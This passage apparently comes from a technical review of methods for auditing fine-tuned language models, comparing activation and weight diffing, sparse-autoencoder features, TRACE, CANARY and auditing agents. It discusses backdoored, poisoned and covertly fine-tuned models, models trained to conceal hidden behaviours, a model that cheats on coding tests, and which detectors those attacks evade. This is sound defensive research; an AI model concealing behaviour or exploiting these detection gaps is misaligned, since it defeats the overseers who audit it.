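The lens works fairly well even when the auditor doesn't have the exact model that was fine-tuned. On ten of the false-fact models, Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tune with the version from before the developer's chat training, so the shift included that training too. GPT-5 did about as well as it had when the comparison used the chat-trained version. This would help a host that has an early public release but not the exact model the customer started from.

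### When the training data is less narrow

That result also suggests that narrow training leaves an unusually strong trace, since it stood out even against the whole of chat training. When Minder and colleagues applied the lens to chat training, which covers many subjects, they found almost no trace. Models adapted to a specialist field with more varied data fell in between. If the auditor finds nothing with the lens, they can't conclude that little has changed.

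The researchers suspected overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by favouring baking whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average shift with the base model's values. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models. Predictions on ordinary web text improved in two of the three, as one would expect if the shift only helped on the training data.

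They then trained models on a mixture of 40,000 false-fact documents and varying amounts of unrelated web text. Adding a tenth as much web text weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, no investigator averaged above a grade of 2 in any setting. Some models, particularly Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less well, which explains part of the weakening. Still, many customers will have varied training data for ordinary reasons, and their fine-tunes may be much harder to read than the 33 test models.

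Three of the same researchers later helped develop a method that works better on mixed data. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two models' logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token. For each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 web texts, they record the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then count how often each token made the top 100. A token that often makes the top 100 in unrelated contexts is a clue to the training data, even if the model would never write it there.

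This method found more relevant words than the lens at every tested ratio of web text to fine-tuning data, up to two to one. GPT-5 also gave better explanations when given those words. The comparison covered only one small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on false facts about baking cakes.

A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter model that holds the 52 false beliefs about reward models and conceals them when asked. In an earlier exercise built around the same beliefs, some teams of human auditors failed even after tens of hours. One pass over web text produced words connected to about a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. The words depended on the text used. Multilingual text produced names of colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and school maths problems produced "odds", which matched a belief about probabilities.

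Kocher and colleagues had the full list of beliefs when they made these matches. An auditor without it would see "aluminum", "calcium" and "copper" and would still have to work out the underlying belief, that answers score higher when they quote atomic numbers. Some words would also be misleading. In many cases, mixing more web text into the training data made pornographic words more prominent, though they were unrelated to the false facts. The researchers recommend the method as a first pass for deciding where to look, and the evidence supports that use.

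The format of the training data may matter as much as its variety. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties, and had an automated investigator audit them with different tools. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, which are examples of the behaviour itself. Twenty of the 33 models used to test the lens were trained on synthetic documents. Customers of a fine-tuning service who upload questions and answers are supplying demonstrations, so the lens may succeed less often on their models than it did in those tests.

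### Features from sparse autoencoders

Words and amplified text describe a shift as a whole. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks it into features, which an auditor can rank and inspect one at a time. Wang and colleagues trained one with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from the model's original training data. To find out what had changed in their misaligned fine-tunes, they went through four steps:

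1. Run the 44 evaluation prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, and average each feature's activation.
2. Rank the features by how much they increased, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it causes misalignment, and subtract it from the misaligned models to see whether it suppresses it.
4. Read the texts that activate the surviving features most strongly, to work out what they represent.

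Ten features remained. The strongest had ranked tenth by increase in activation, and it responded most to quotations from morally dubious characters and to prompts that tell a chatbot to play an unrestricted persona. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others related to sarcasm, including one that responded to long passages of satirical bad advice. Few people would have thought to include sarcasm in a list of dangerous traits.

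Wang and colleagues used the toxic persona feature they had found to detect misalignment. The increase in its activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the comparison, and for the most relevant features a single prompt was enough to tell them apart. Its activation also rose noticeably when 5% of the training data was bad code or bad health advice, even though the behavioural test still showed no misalignment. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, which scored zero on that test but had become more deceptive in other ways.

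A feature discovered without a trait list had become a known direction, so a provider could now add it to its fixed set and project the activation shift from every new fine-tune of the same base model onto it. Open-ended comparison can therefore find directions for later use in routine screening.

But the discovery depended on knowing what to look for. The 44 prompts were chosen because they bring out misalignment, and the third step kept only features that affected it. Wang and colleagues repeated the first two steps with the fine-tuning data in place of the evaluation prompts. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, so an auditor who read all 100 descriptions might have spotted them. The researchers did not know how to do the third step for a behaviour nobody had identified, and they called their study a relatively straightforward audit because the misbehaviour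 was already known, common and easy to grade.

The reader of the descriptions still has a lot of sorting to do. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, using harmful and harmless fine-tunes on medicine, law and security. They subtracted the harmless fine-tune from the harmful one on the same subject, which removed changes that came from the subject alone. Most of the 200 features that rose furthest still had no apparent connection with alignment, and many tracked the structure of a conversation or particular tokens.

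The researchers read the descriptions and picked about 30 candidates per model, favouring features for jailbreaks, deception, toxic content and mockery, and features for refusal and safety that had fallen. About a fifth of the candidates caused misalignment when added to a harmless model. The most effective one made 62% of Gemma 3 27B's answers misaligned, compared with 35% after the harmful fine-tuning. But the size of a feature's rise did not predict how much misalignment it caused, and features picked at random from the same 200 caused almost none.

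So the useful step was selecting features by meaning, and the people selecting had a good idea of what misalignment looks like. If a fine-tune had changed a model in an entirely unfamiliar way, its features would have been among the 200, but a reader would have had little reason to notice them. Vetter and colleagues also had a matched harmless fine-tune for every harmful one, which an auditor checking a customer's model usually won't have.

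Wang and colleagues warn that longer and broader tuning may change a model so much that the features an autoencoder learned from the original no longer describe it well. They suggest that crosscoders, which learn features from both models together, may be needed. But *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which proposes a new version of that method, argues that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to detect the subtle shifts that narrow fine-tuning causes.

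### CANARY

A provider with thousands of fine-tunes can't read 200 descriptions for each. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, offers a single score that needs no trait labels and no generated text. The auditor runs 10 to 30 prompts through both models and takes the activation shift at the last token, Δh. The score for a prompt x is

S(x) = ‖Dec(mask(Enc(Δh(x))))‖²

Enc converts the shift into the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model. The mask zeroes the features that mostly reflect style, such as formatting and punctuation, and Dec converts the rest back into a vector. The score is that vector's squared length, averaged over the prompts. It measures how far the model moved, excluding style changes, regardless of direction.

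Parekh tested it mainly on Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned on medical advice, 1% to 20% of which was harmful. The AUROC was 1.000 at every level. A method that exaggerates the difference between the two models' outputs revealed no harmful answers until the share reached 7.5%. As controls, Parekh fine-tuned the same model on a harmless legal persona and on random tokens. The AUROC was about 0.5 for both, meaning their scores looked like those of a clean fine-tune. On its face, an auditor would want this kind of score because it responds to harmful training and is unaffected by other changes.

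It is hard to see why the score should do that, because nothing in the formula refers to harm. A legal persona changes content as well as style, so the mask should not remove it. If Parekh used medical prompts to score the controls, the legal training may just have had little effect on those prompts. Two harmless controls on one small model are also far too few to represent customers' fine-tunes.

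The amount of harmful data also made oddly little difference. The gap between contaminated and clean scores was 3.28 standard deviations when 1% of the data was harmful and 3.67 when 20% was. Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable amount assumes that the score rises in proportion to the harmful share, which doesn't fit these figures. The score may reflect some other difference between the training runs.

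The AUROC also seems to mean something different here. Parekh compares the scores of one suspect model with those of a harmless fine-tune of the same base, so a value of 1.000 means that the two sets of scores don't overlap. It does not show that the method would correctly rank a varied collection of customers' models. The comparison also requires a clean fine-tune, so the method needs a harmless example even though it uses no labelled harmful data.

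Performance fell in two of Parekh's own tests. With rank-4 adapters, the AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.86. Parekh presents these adapters as a way to evade detection that also limits how much harm an attacker can build in, but low-rank adapters are a standard way to fine-tune with limited compute. On SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was about 0.82 with 5% harmful data. Scores for clean fine-tunes of that model varied much more, which made a contaminated one harder to detect. None of the four models had more than about 2 billion parameters.

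Parekh found evidence that the features are linked to the behaviour. Suppressing 16 of them in a contaminated model cut its rate of harmful answers from 70% to 10% without making its text less fluent. In a separate test of spotting individual harmful prompts, the score reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.88 for the unfiltered length of the shift. Comparing the two models' output probabilities, which requires no autoencoder, also reached 0.96.

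### Reading the weights

All these methods depend on the auditor choosing inputs that show the change, but the difference between the two models' weights is the same whatever the input. Singular value decomposition splits each matrix of weight differences into a sum of simple parts, ranked by strength. Each part responds to one direction in the matrix's input and writes to one direction in its output, so the strongest parts show which directions the fine-tuning affected most.

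Zhong and Raghunathan (*Watch the Weights*, 2025) take the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices in every layer. They record how closely the activations on ordinary user traffic line up with each direction, and flag any later input whose activations fall outside the usual range. In nine backdoored setups, the method caught between 56% and 100% of the inputs containing a trigger and falsely flagged about 1% of ordinary ones. It worked better on low-rank adapters than on fully fine-tuned models.

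This method monitors a model in use and flags suspicious inputs as they arrive, so a provider couldn't use it by itself to reject a fine-tune beforehand. But the same directions can show what a model's developers focused on. Zhong and Raghunathan examined three public chat models and found signs of training on marketing strategies and on writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. They confirmed several findings in training data that one developer had published.

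*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (ICML 2026) goes further and keeps only the strongest direction of each weight difference. On the AuditBench models, this greatly improved auditing where the hidden behaviour came from synthetic documents, but barely helped where it came from conversation transcripts. Sheshadri and colleagues found the same divide, and transcripts are closer to what a customer would upload.

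### TRACE and its reference fine-tunes

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also compares weights. Its method, TRACE, measures how much an unknown fine-tune resembles fine-tunes whose purpose is known, rather than trying to interpret the weight difference directly.

For each base model, the researchers train up to 16 small fine-tunes of each of three kinds. One kind learns to comply with harmful requests, another learns to refuse them, and the third learns ordinary tasks such as chat, maths and code. Treating each weight change as one long vector, they average the harmful fine-tunes to get μ_C. They average the other two kinds separately, then take the midpoint to get μ_N, the harmless reference. Given an unknown fine-tune with weight change ΔW, they find the non-negative numbers γ_C and γ_N that bring the right-hand side closest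 to it:

ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N

The TRACE score is the harmful share of that combination:

s = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N)

If the best fit is 0.2 of the harmful reference and 0.6 of the harmless one, the score is 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. This does not mean that a quarter of the training data was harmful. The same mixture also gets different scores on different base models.

The score very reliably orders fine-tunes of the same base model by their share of harmful data. Bao and colleagues trained 760 fine-tunes of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, varying the harmful share from 0% to 100%. The rank correlation between that share and the score was between 0.986 and 0.992, where 1 means a perfect ordering. It held up in runs of 10,000 examples drawn mostly from 13 varied sources, with at most 10% harmful data. The Activation Difference Lens failed when half the data was unrelated. Bao and colleagues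 did not test the lens, and its task is harder because it must describe a fine-tune without any examples, but the contrast suggests that a method can be much more sensitive when it is given a trait to look for.

A high score could mean only that a model had seen many dangerous questions in training. To rule this out, Bao and colleagues trained fine-tunes in pairs. Both models in a pair saw the same harmful questions and the same harmless examples, in the same order and with the same random seed, but one was trained to comply with the harmful questions and the other to refuse them. TRACE separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.99. Customers building a safer chatbot need to train it on many harmful questions paired with refusals, and a check that couldn't separate the two groups would wrongly flag their model.

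All the refusals in this test came from eight stock replies, which the refusing reference fine-tunes had also learned. A real customer's refusals would vary much more, so the 0.99 might overstate how easily they can be told apart from compliance.

Bao and colleagues then compared TRACE with other methods in four settings. The first used the same data sources as the references, the second was the paired test, the third took its harmful examples from a different public dataset, and the fourth used new data that the researchers wrote. The table gives the AUROC for some of the methods, averaged over the four base models.

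| Method | Same sources | Paired with refusals | Different harmful dataset | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CANARY, as rebuilt by Bao and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Size of the weight change | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| *Watch the Weights*, as adapted by Bao and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

TRACE did better on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, probably because the harmful fine-tunes in the last two settings all had at least 5% harmful data, and smaller amounts are harder to detect. In a separate test against harmless fine-tunes, TRACE's AUROC was 0.995 with 5% harmful data but 0.72 with 1%. Most runs had only 100 examples, so 1% was a single harmful example.

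CANARY's AUROC in that test was 0.55 at 1%, against the 1.000 that Parekh reported. Some of the difference may come from the re-test. Parekh had released no official code, so Bao and colleagues rebuilt the method from its description. They also used larger models and low-rank adapters, and Parekh's own results were weaker with adapters. Because they were testing a rival to their own method, they had less reason to optimize it. But adapters on models of this size are a realistic case for a fine-tuning service, and in two of the four settings CANARY did worse than measuring the size of the weight change. Until somebody reproduces the perfect score on larger models, a provider should not rely on it.

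The table is weaker evidence about *Watch the Weights*. That method normally uses two matrices that these fine-tunes left unchanged, so Bao and colleagues had to apply it to different ones. It also flags inputs instead of scoring whole models, so they had to invent a score for it.

TRACE's score is also somewhat related to a model's behavior. Across 300 fine-tunes, models with higher scores gave in more often to attempts to extract harmful answers, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.93. Much of this correlation came from differences between the three kinds of training. Once the researchers accounted for the kind and length of training, it fell to between 0.30 and 0.52 for three of the base models and was slightly negative for the fourth. TRACE is better at identifying the kind of training a model received than at predicting how badly it will behave.

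TRACE did much worse on a harm its references didn't include. Bao and colleagues trained backdoored models that gave toxic replies when a trigger appeared in the prompt and behaved normally otherwise. TRACE's AUROC was 0.232, far worse than guessing, because it usually rated a backdoored model as less harmful than a clean one. It did so every time when a quarter or more of the training data contained the trigger. A missing trigger can hide a backdoor from measurements averaged over ordinary prompts, but it can't explain this result because TRACE uses no prompts. TRACE could only describe the weight change as a mixture of its references, none of which was a backdoored model.

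Adding 24 backdoored reference fine-tunes for each base model raised the AUROC to 0.721, with results ranging from 0.99 for Qwen to 0.56 for OLMo. With eight of these references, the AUROC was only about 0.35. The added references used the same trigger and dataset as the test models, so the improvement may not carry over to a backdoor built differently. Adding them also made TRACE somewhat worse at its original task, where its AUROC on new data fell from 1.00 to 0.95.

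Reference fine-tunes therefore bring back a list, made of training examples instead of named directions. Somebody still has to think of each harm in advance, collect data that teaches it and train models on that data. This list has an advantage over trait directions, because the provider only has to know that the training examples were harmful and does not have to show that a vector labelled "harmlessness" really measures harmlessness. But like a list of trait directions, it covers only the harms somebody thought to include, and the most accurate automatic score works only for those harms. Other methods can turn up something unexpected, such as a fondness for chocolate in recipes, but they produce words and features that an investigator still has to judge.

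## The case for testing data and behaviour instead

A customer's users see a model's answers but never its activations, so any harm to them comes from the answers. A clinic's chatbot can harm someone by giving dangerous advice, but an odd trait profile does no harm if the chatbot always answers well. Researchers who develop internal checks themselves use the training data or graded answers to decide which fine-tunes count as harmful. A projection can therefore at best predict the result of a check that the provider could run directly. That prediction can fail, as distance along the dominant axis did for two of Nghiem and colleagues' Llama fine-tunes. A projection might also look normal in a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests.

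The provider already has the training file too. An auditor who reads it can still miss a loss of safety, as Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues also warn in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, but the file is a good guide to what to test. If the same odd phrase appears in every example, the auditor can put it in a prompt and see what the model does.

Behavioural tests don't need a list of traits either. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares ways of finding unexpected differences in how two models behave. Asking a language model to describe the differences worked about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and usually gave more abstract descriptions.

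### An agent that audits fine-tunes

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) is the most direct test of this approach. Its auditor is an agent, meaning a language model (here Claude Sonnet 4) that chooses and uses tools over many steps. The agent can read examples from the training file, get a summary of the whole file, ask the base model and the fine-tune the same question, and run Python code. It can also run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either in its standard form or tailored to something in the training data. It then gives the fine-tune a risk score from 0 to 10.

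Egler and colleagues tested the agent on 13 fine-tunes of OpenAI models. Eight were attacks:

- two prompt-based jailbreaks
- two covert attacks that use encoded text
- one dataset with 1% harmful examples
- one case of emergent misalignment
- one backdoor
- one case of subliminal learning, in which harmless-looking output from a misaligned model passes on its misalignment

The five harmless fine-tunes included difficult cases, such as Kashmiri text and insecure code written for teaching. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged nothing in most of the attack datasets. In the dataset with 1% harmful examples, it flagged only harmless examples.

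The researchers ran more than 1,400 audits. For each set of tools, they audited every fine-tune 20 times, which gave 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones. The table shows how often the agent caught a harmful model at three false positive rates.

| Tools | Caught at 0% | Caught at 1% | Caught at 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
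| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Dataset and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Dataset, questions, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Dataset, questions, summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Dataset, questions, tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Dataset, questions, tailored benchmark, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
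| All of these and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

The headline result, in the last row, is a 56.2% detection rate at a 1% false positive rate. It is fragile because 1% of 100 harmless audits is a single audit. Removing Python lowers the detection rate from 56.2% to 4.2% at a 1% false positive rate but hardly changes it at 5%, so the difference probably comes from a few harmless audits that happened to score very high. Combining the dataset, questions and tailored benchmark looks like a safer choice, since it caught 45.3% with no false positives and had the highest AUROC.

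The dataset was the most useful single tool. Without it, an agent that could only question the two models did little better than guessing, since many of these models misbehave only under particular conditions. One of the jailbroken models gave harmful answers to 84% of the benchmark when the agent tailored the system prompt to the training data, and to 10% with an ordinary system prompt. This is good evidence for using data and behaviour together rather than behaviour alone.

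With all the tools, the agent caught every type of attack at least some of the time. The backdoor received some of the highest risk scores, and Egler and colleagues suspect this is because the auditor's training included papers about backdoored models. Subliminal learning was the hardest to catch. One of the two covert attacks was harder to catch than the other because the agent struggled to decode its text. The agent also usually missed the dataset with 1% harmful examples until it could get a summary of the whole file.

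Some harmless fine-tunes also scored high, occasionally with good reason. The Kashmiri model sometimes answered harmful requests, though not very helpfully, and the agent got a harmful answer from a model trained on ordinary instructions. A skilled enough auditor can jailbreak a harmless model, so the provider has to decide how much loss of safety is acceptable before judging whether such a score is a mistake.

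Combining several audits greatly improved detection. Egler and colleagues gave the reports of ten agents to another agent, which investigated further and set the final score. Using only the dataset and questions, this caught 49.4% of harmful cases with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent. Anthropic saw a similar gain in 2025 when its agents searched for a hidden goal in a test model. Single agents tended to fixate on early ideas and found the goal 13% of the time, while combining many investigations raised this to 42%. Anthropic found that searching the training data and using interpretability tools were both key to success, which weakens the case for leaving out the model's internals.

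### Conversation against internals

AuditBench allows a broader comparison between talking to a model and looking inside it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering every user or inventing citations about AI safety. They taught each behaviour either with 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which showed it, or with 40,000 synthetic documents describing it. They then made two versions of each model, using a weaker and a stronger method to train it not to admit the behaviour, for a total of 56 models. Before this last step, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on transcripts confessed on about 9%. After the stronger method, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

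The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It made up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

Auditing through chat alone succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools, which also did not use the model's internals, succeeded 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% of the time. Each had a second language model write many varied prompts, then returned all the replies together. The tool closest to the trait directions discussed here added a direction for honesty to the model's activations, and it reduced success to 22.3%.

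How the five internal tools compared with chat alone depended on how the model was trained. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, the tools averaged 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone. On transcript-trained models with the same concealment training, they made almost no difference. With the stronger concealment training, they scored 3 to 4 points below chat alone on both kinds of model. Providers' customers submit files that resemble the transcripts, so a provider should expect little from these particular tools.

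But AuditBench's internal tools examined only the fine-tuned model, so the benchmark did not test activation comparisons such as the Activation Difference Lens, which compares the fine-tuned model with its base. The investigator also had no access to the training data. And since every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour, the benchmark cannot measure a false positive rate.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can be accurate by itself and still not help the investigator. They call this the tool-to-agent gap, and measured it by checking whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour, then seeing whether an agent with the tool actually identified it. They give three reasons for the gap:

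- **Agents didn't use the tools enough.** In two thirds of the runs that offered a plain text-completion tool, the agent never used it.
- **Noisy output distracted them.** Agents that read summaries of conversations from another auditing program questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone.
- **They failed to draw the right conclusion.** One model cheated at programming tasks by writing in the answers to the tests. Its sparse autoencoder features pointed to the format of programming problems, but agents went on to ask generic questions about puzzles.

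A trait profile avoids the first problem if a program automatically checks every fine-tune, but the other two could still affect a reviewer who has to interpret seven numbers.

Internals also often add little because some models will explain their decisions truthfully when asked. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following a hidden rule. Some learned to explain the rule truthfully, while others gave a false explanation or none. Where explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. Where they were missing or false, tools that measure how strongly each input affects the decision improved predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit.

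*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found a similar pattern in 163 models with planted medical biases about a patient's race, age or gender. Auditors without internal tools did better on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). All three internal tools helped with the racial bias, but steering with an honesty direction made results worse for the age bias.

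Some methods are hard to classify as either reading internals or testing data and behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B in hundreds of ways, each with a known behaviour, and then trained one adapter that makes all of these models describe their own behaviour when asked. With this adapter, the AuditBench investigator succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 44% for the best tool that reads internals. Shenoy and colleagues put the next-best tool of any kind at 53%, but Sheshadri and colleagues' figure of 58.0% would make the lead very small. The adapter also identified the harmful behaviour in 57.8% of attempts on nine covertly trained models, without access to their training data. Building it requires hundreds of fine-tuned models but reusing it takes little effort, which would suit a provider. However, it often reports behaviours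 that a model does not have.

Researchers planted the behaviours in all of these test models. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that interpretability results on such models depend strongly on how the models were trained, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool's benefits carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. This uncertainty applies equally to results for and against internal tools.

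### What behavioural tests miss

Behavioural tests cover only what somebody asks, and they need many answers to find a rare behaviour. Suppose a fine-tune gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 replies. The 72 questions that Nghiem and colleagues used would have about a 7% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.999⁷²). For a 95% chance, an auditor would need to collect and grade about 3,000 answers. Anthropic's agents had the same trouble when they built tests for specified behaviours, and failed mostly on a few subtle or rare ones.

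An internal change may be measurable before it affects many answers. Parekh claims this for CANARY, and OpenAI's researchers found it, with better evidence, for the toxic persona feature.

Testing the data also requires access to it, which a platform that hosts public models may not have. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) addresses this situation for models poisoned to misbehave on one kind of task. The auditor has no poisoned examples and no input known to trigger the problem, so they have to work out both which task is affected and what the model learned to say.

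### Screening first, then testing

A provider can combine the two approaches by running a low-compute internal check on every fine-tune and a full behavioural audit only on those it flags. As a rough illustration, suppose a provider receives 10,000 fine-tunes, of which 100 are harmful. The audit catches 56.2% of harmful models and wrongly fails 1% of harmless ones, the same rates as Egler and colleagues' audit with all its tools. The table compares auditing every model with screening them first, using either of two internal checks. One check has the error rates that Nghiem and colleagues measured on new datasets (1.8% missed, 2.0% falsely flagged), and the other has much higher ones.

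| Design | Audits needed | Harmful models caught | Harmless models failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit everything | 10,000 | 56 | 99 |
| Screen with the measured error rates, then audit | 296 | 55 | 2 |
| Screen that misses 30% and falsely flags 20%, then audit | 2,050 | 39 | 20 |

With the better screen, the provider runs 97% fewer audits and catches one fewer harmful model. It also fails far fewer innocent customers, because a harmless fine-tune now fails only if both the screen and the audit flag it. If the provider audited every model, most of the models it failed would be harmless.

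These figures are optimistic. They assume the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but a harmless fine-tune that has lost a little safety could well trigger both. The screen's error rates were also measured on emergent misalignment, while most of the attacks in the audit were of other kinds. A backdoor that doesn't show up on neutral prompts would pass the screen and never reach the audit.

For the screen to save money, its cost must be less than the cost of the audits it avoids. If s is the cost of screening one fine-tune, t the cost of auditing one and q the share that the screen flags, this means

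s < t(1 − q)

Even the worse screen meets this condition if it costs less than 79% of an audit. The screen can produce some false alarms because the audit can correct them, but nothing later corrects a miss. If the screen misses a share m of harmful models and the audit catches a share d of those it receives, the system catches (1 − m)d of them. With the better screen, improving the audit would help more than improving the screen further. Eliminating the screen's misses would catch about one more of the 100 harmful models, while raising the audit's detection rate to 80% would catch 23 more.

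A provider may not need to save the money. In Egler and colleagues' experiment, a simple audit cost about $1 and the average fine-tune cost $120, so a provider could audit every fine-tune for less than 1% of what customers pay. But some fine-tunes cost far less. The training that removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards cost at most $0.20, a fifth of the price of a $1 audit. The screen also becomes more worthwhile as the audit gets more thorough. An audit with ten agents and a supervisor would cost over $10, and any stage that needs a person to read transcripts would cost much more.

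The provider must also decide whether to show the auditing agent the trait profile. Egler and colleagues expect that internal tools would improve their agent, and a large fall in harmlessness might give the agent a starting point. But AuditBench agents wasted effort on misleading leads, and *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that what an automated auditor elicits from a model can depend on the context it is given. The provider could test whether the profile helps by running the same audits with and without it.

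Finding out what the screen misses is harder. Auditing a random sample of the models that passed would reveal little, because even with the worse screen, only 30 of those 7,950 models would be harmful. A sample of 300 would contain about one of them, and the audit would have only slightly better than even odds of catching it. The provider would learn more by screening known harmful fine-tunes of many kinds and counting how many reach the audit. For the kinds that don't, it needs another way to detect them. It could, for example, automatically summarize every training file and audit the model whenever either the summary or the trait profile looks suspicious.

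## Do the directions measure the traits they are named after?

A provider that investigates a fine-tune because its harmlessness projection fell assumes that the direction measures harmlessness. Researchers mostly test a direction by steering, which means adding it to the activations while the model writes. The "evil" direction passes this test if adding it makes the text more evil. An auditor instead infers a change in the trait from a shift along the direction. A direction can pass the steering test and still give misleading readings, and for some traits the steering test hardly works.

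### Persona directions

Zeng and colleagues tried to steer 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The traits cover a clinician's manner, general character, primary-school teaching and work as an agent. A judge model scored each trait from 0 to 100, with and without steering. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and steering added no more than 10 points. They called it steerable if it started below 70 and steering added at least 10 points. They called it intractable if it started low and steering barely raised its score, or if they could not extract a usable direction.

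| Model | Natural | Steerable | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 28 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, without "evil" | 29 | 18 | 5 |

The natural traits include empathy, trustworthiness and ethical conduct as an agent, which a provider would not want a fine-tune to lose, but their directions are hard to test. The models already score highly on these traits, so adding the direction can't raise the scores much. The nine agentic traits gained only 3.8 points on average in Qwen3-8B and 2.4 in gpt-oss-20b. Subtracting the direction and checking whether the trait falls would be a better test, but Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not do this systematically. They also did not compare their vectors with random ones of the same length, or with vectors built from shuffled labels. Without those controls, it is unclear how much of each gain came from the particular direction and how much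 from disturbing the model.

The recipe failed for "evil" in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write evil answers whenever the word "evil" appeared in its instructions, which left no evil answers to average. The researchers instead used a public fine-tune of the same model that puts finishing a task ahead of honesty and consent. Its answers averaged 56 out of 100 for evil under the evil instruction and 4 under the opposite one. When they added the resulting vector to the original gpt-oss-20b, its answers averaged up to 62, though with a standard deviation of 44.

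Safety training can make a harmful trait harder to measure, and the auditor may need a less safe relative of the model to get a direction at all. A direction borrowed from that relative may also reflect its other habits, such as neglecting consent to get a job done, which is not the same as malice. Nghiem and colleagues avoid the need for harmful answers by recording activations before the model responds, but those activations may already reflect a coming refusal, so the direction could partly measure refusal.

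Thorough testing is also slow. Trying five layers and six steering strengths took about 13 GPU-hours per trait on gpt-oss-20b and about 10 on Qwen3-8B. At 13 GPU-hours per trait, testing all 53 traits on one GPU would take about four weeks, and testing seven would take almost four days. Zeng and colleagues offer a shortcut that, for most traits, uses the model's unsteered answers to 20 to 40 questions to predict whether the trait can be steered. It agreed with the full test for 92.5% of traits in one model and 88.5% in the other. But the auditor would still have to validate the direction, because the shortcut predicts only whether a trait can be steered.

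Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, ran the random and shuffled controls for the evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous traits in OLMo-3-7B. For the shuffled control, they took the answers that had produced the real vector, flipped each answer's label with probability one half, and recomputed the difference. They repeated both controls three times at five points in the model's pretraining. Neither control raised the traits much, while the real vectors had 3 to 10 times the effect.

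This is good evidence that the vectors capture something specific, but it doesn't show that they capture the trait. Evil answers differ from harmless ones in tone, subject and how they treat other people. Shuffling the labels removes all of these differences at once, so the control can't show which of them the vector captured.

Another of their experiments suggests that the kind of text used to build a vector matters. They built three "evil" vectors, one from descriptions of an evil character, one from dialogue and one from short stories. All three made the model's text more evil, but each pair had a cosine similarity below 0.5. If a fine-tune moved a model exactly along one of these vectors, projecting the shift onto another would capture less than half of its size. The vectors also produced different kinds of evil. The description vector led to more attacks in response to a bruised ego,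 and the dialogue vector led to more harm in the name of a cause. Changing the judge model that selected the answers hardly changed the vectors.

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tested whether projections onto trait vectors measure the traits. They had Claude Haiku 3.5 write system prompts asking for a trait at each level from 1 to 5, then projected Llama 3.2 3B's activation at the end of each prompt onto the trait's vector. The requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the projections for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, but about 56% for sycophancy and only 34% for hallucination.

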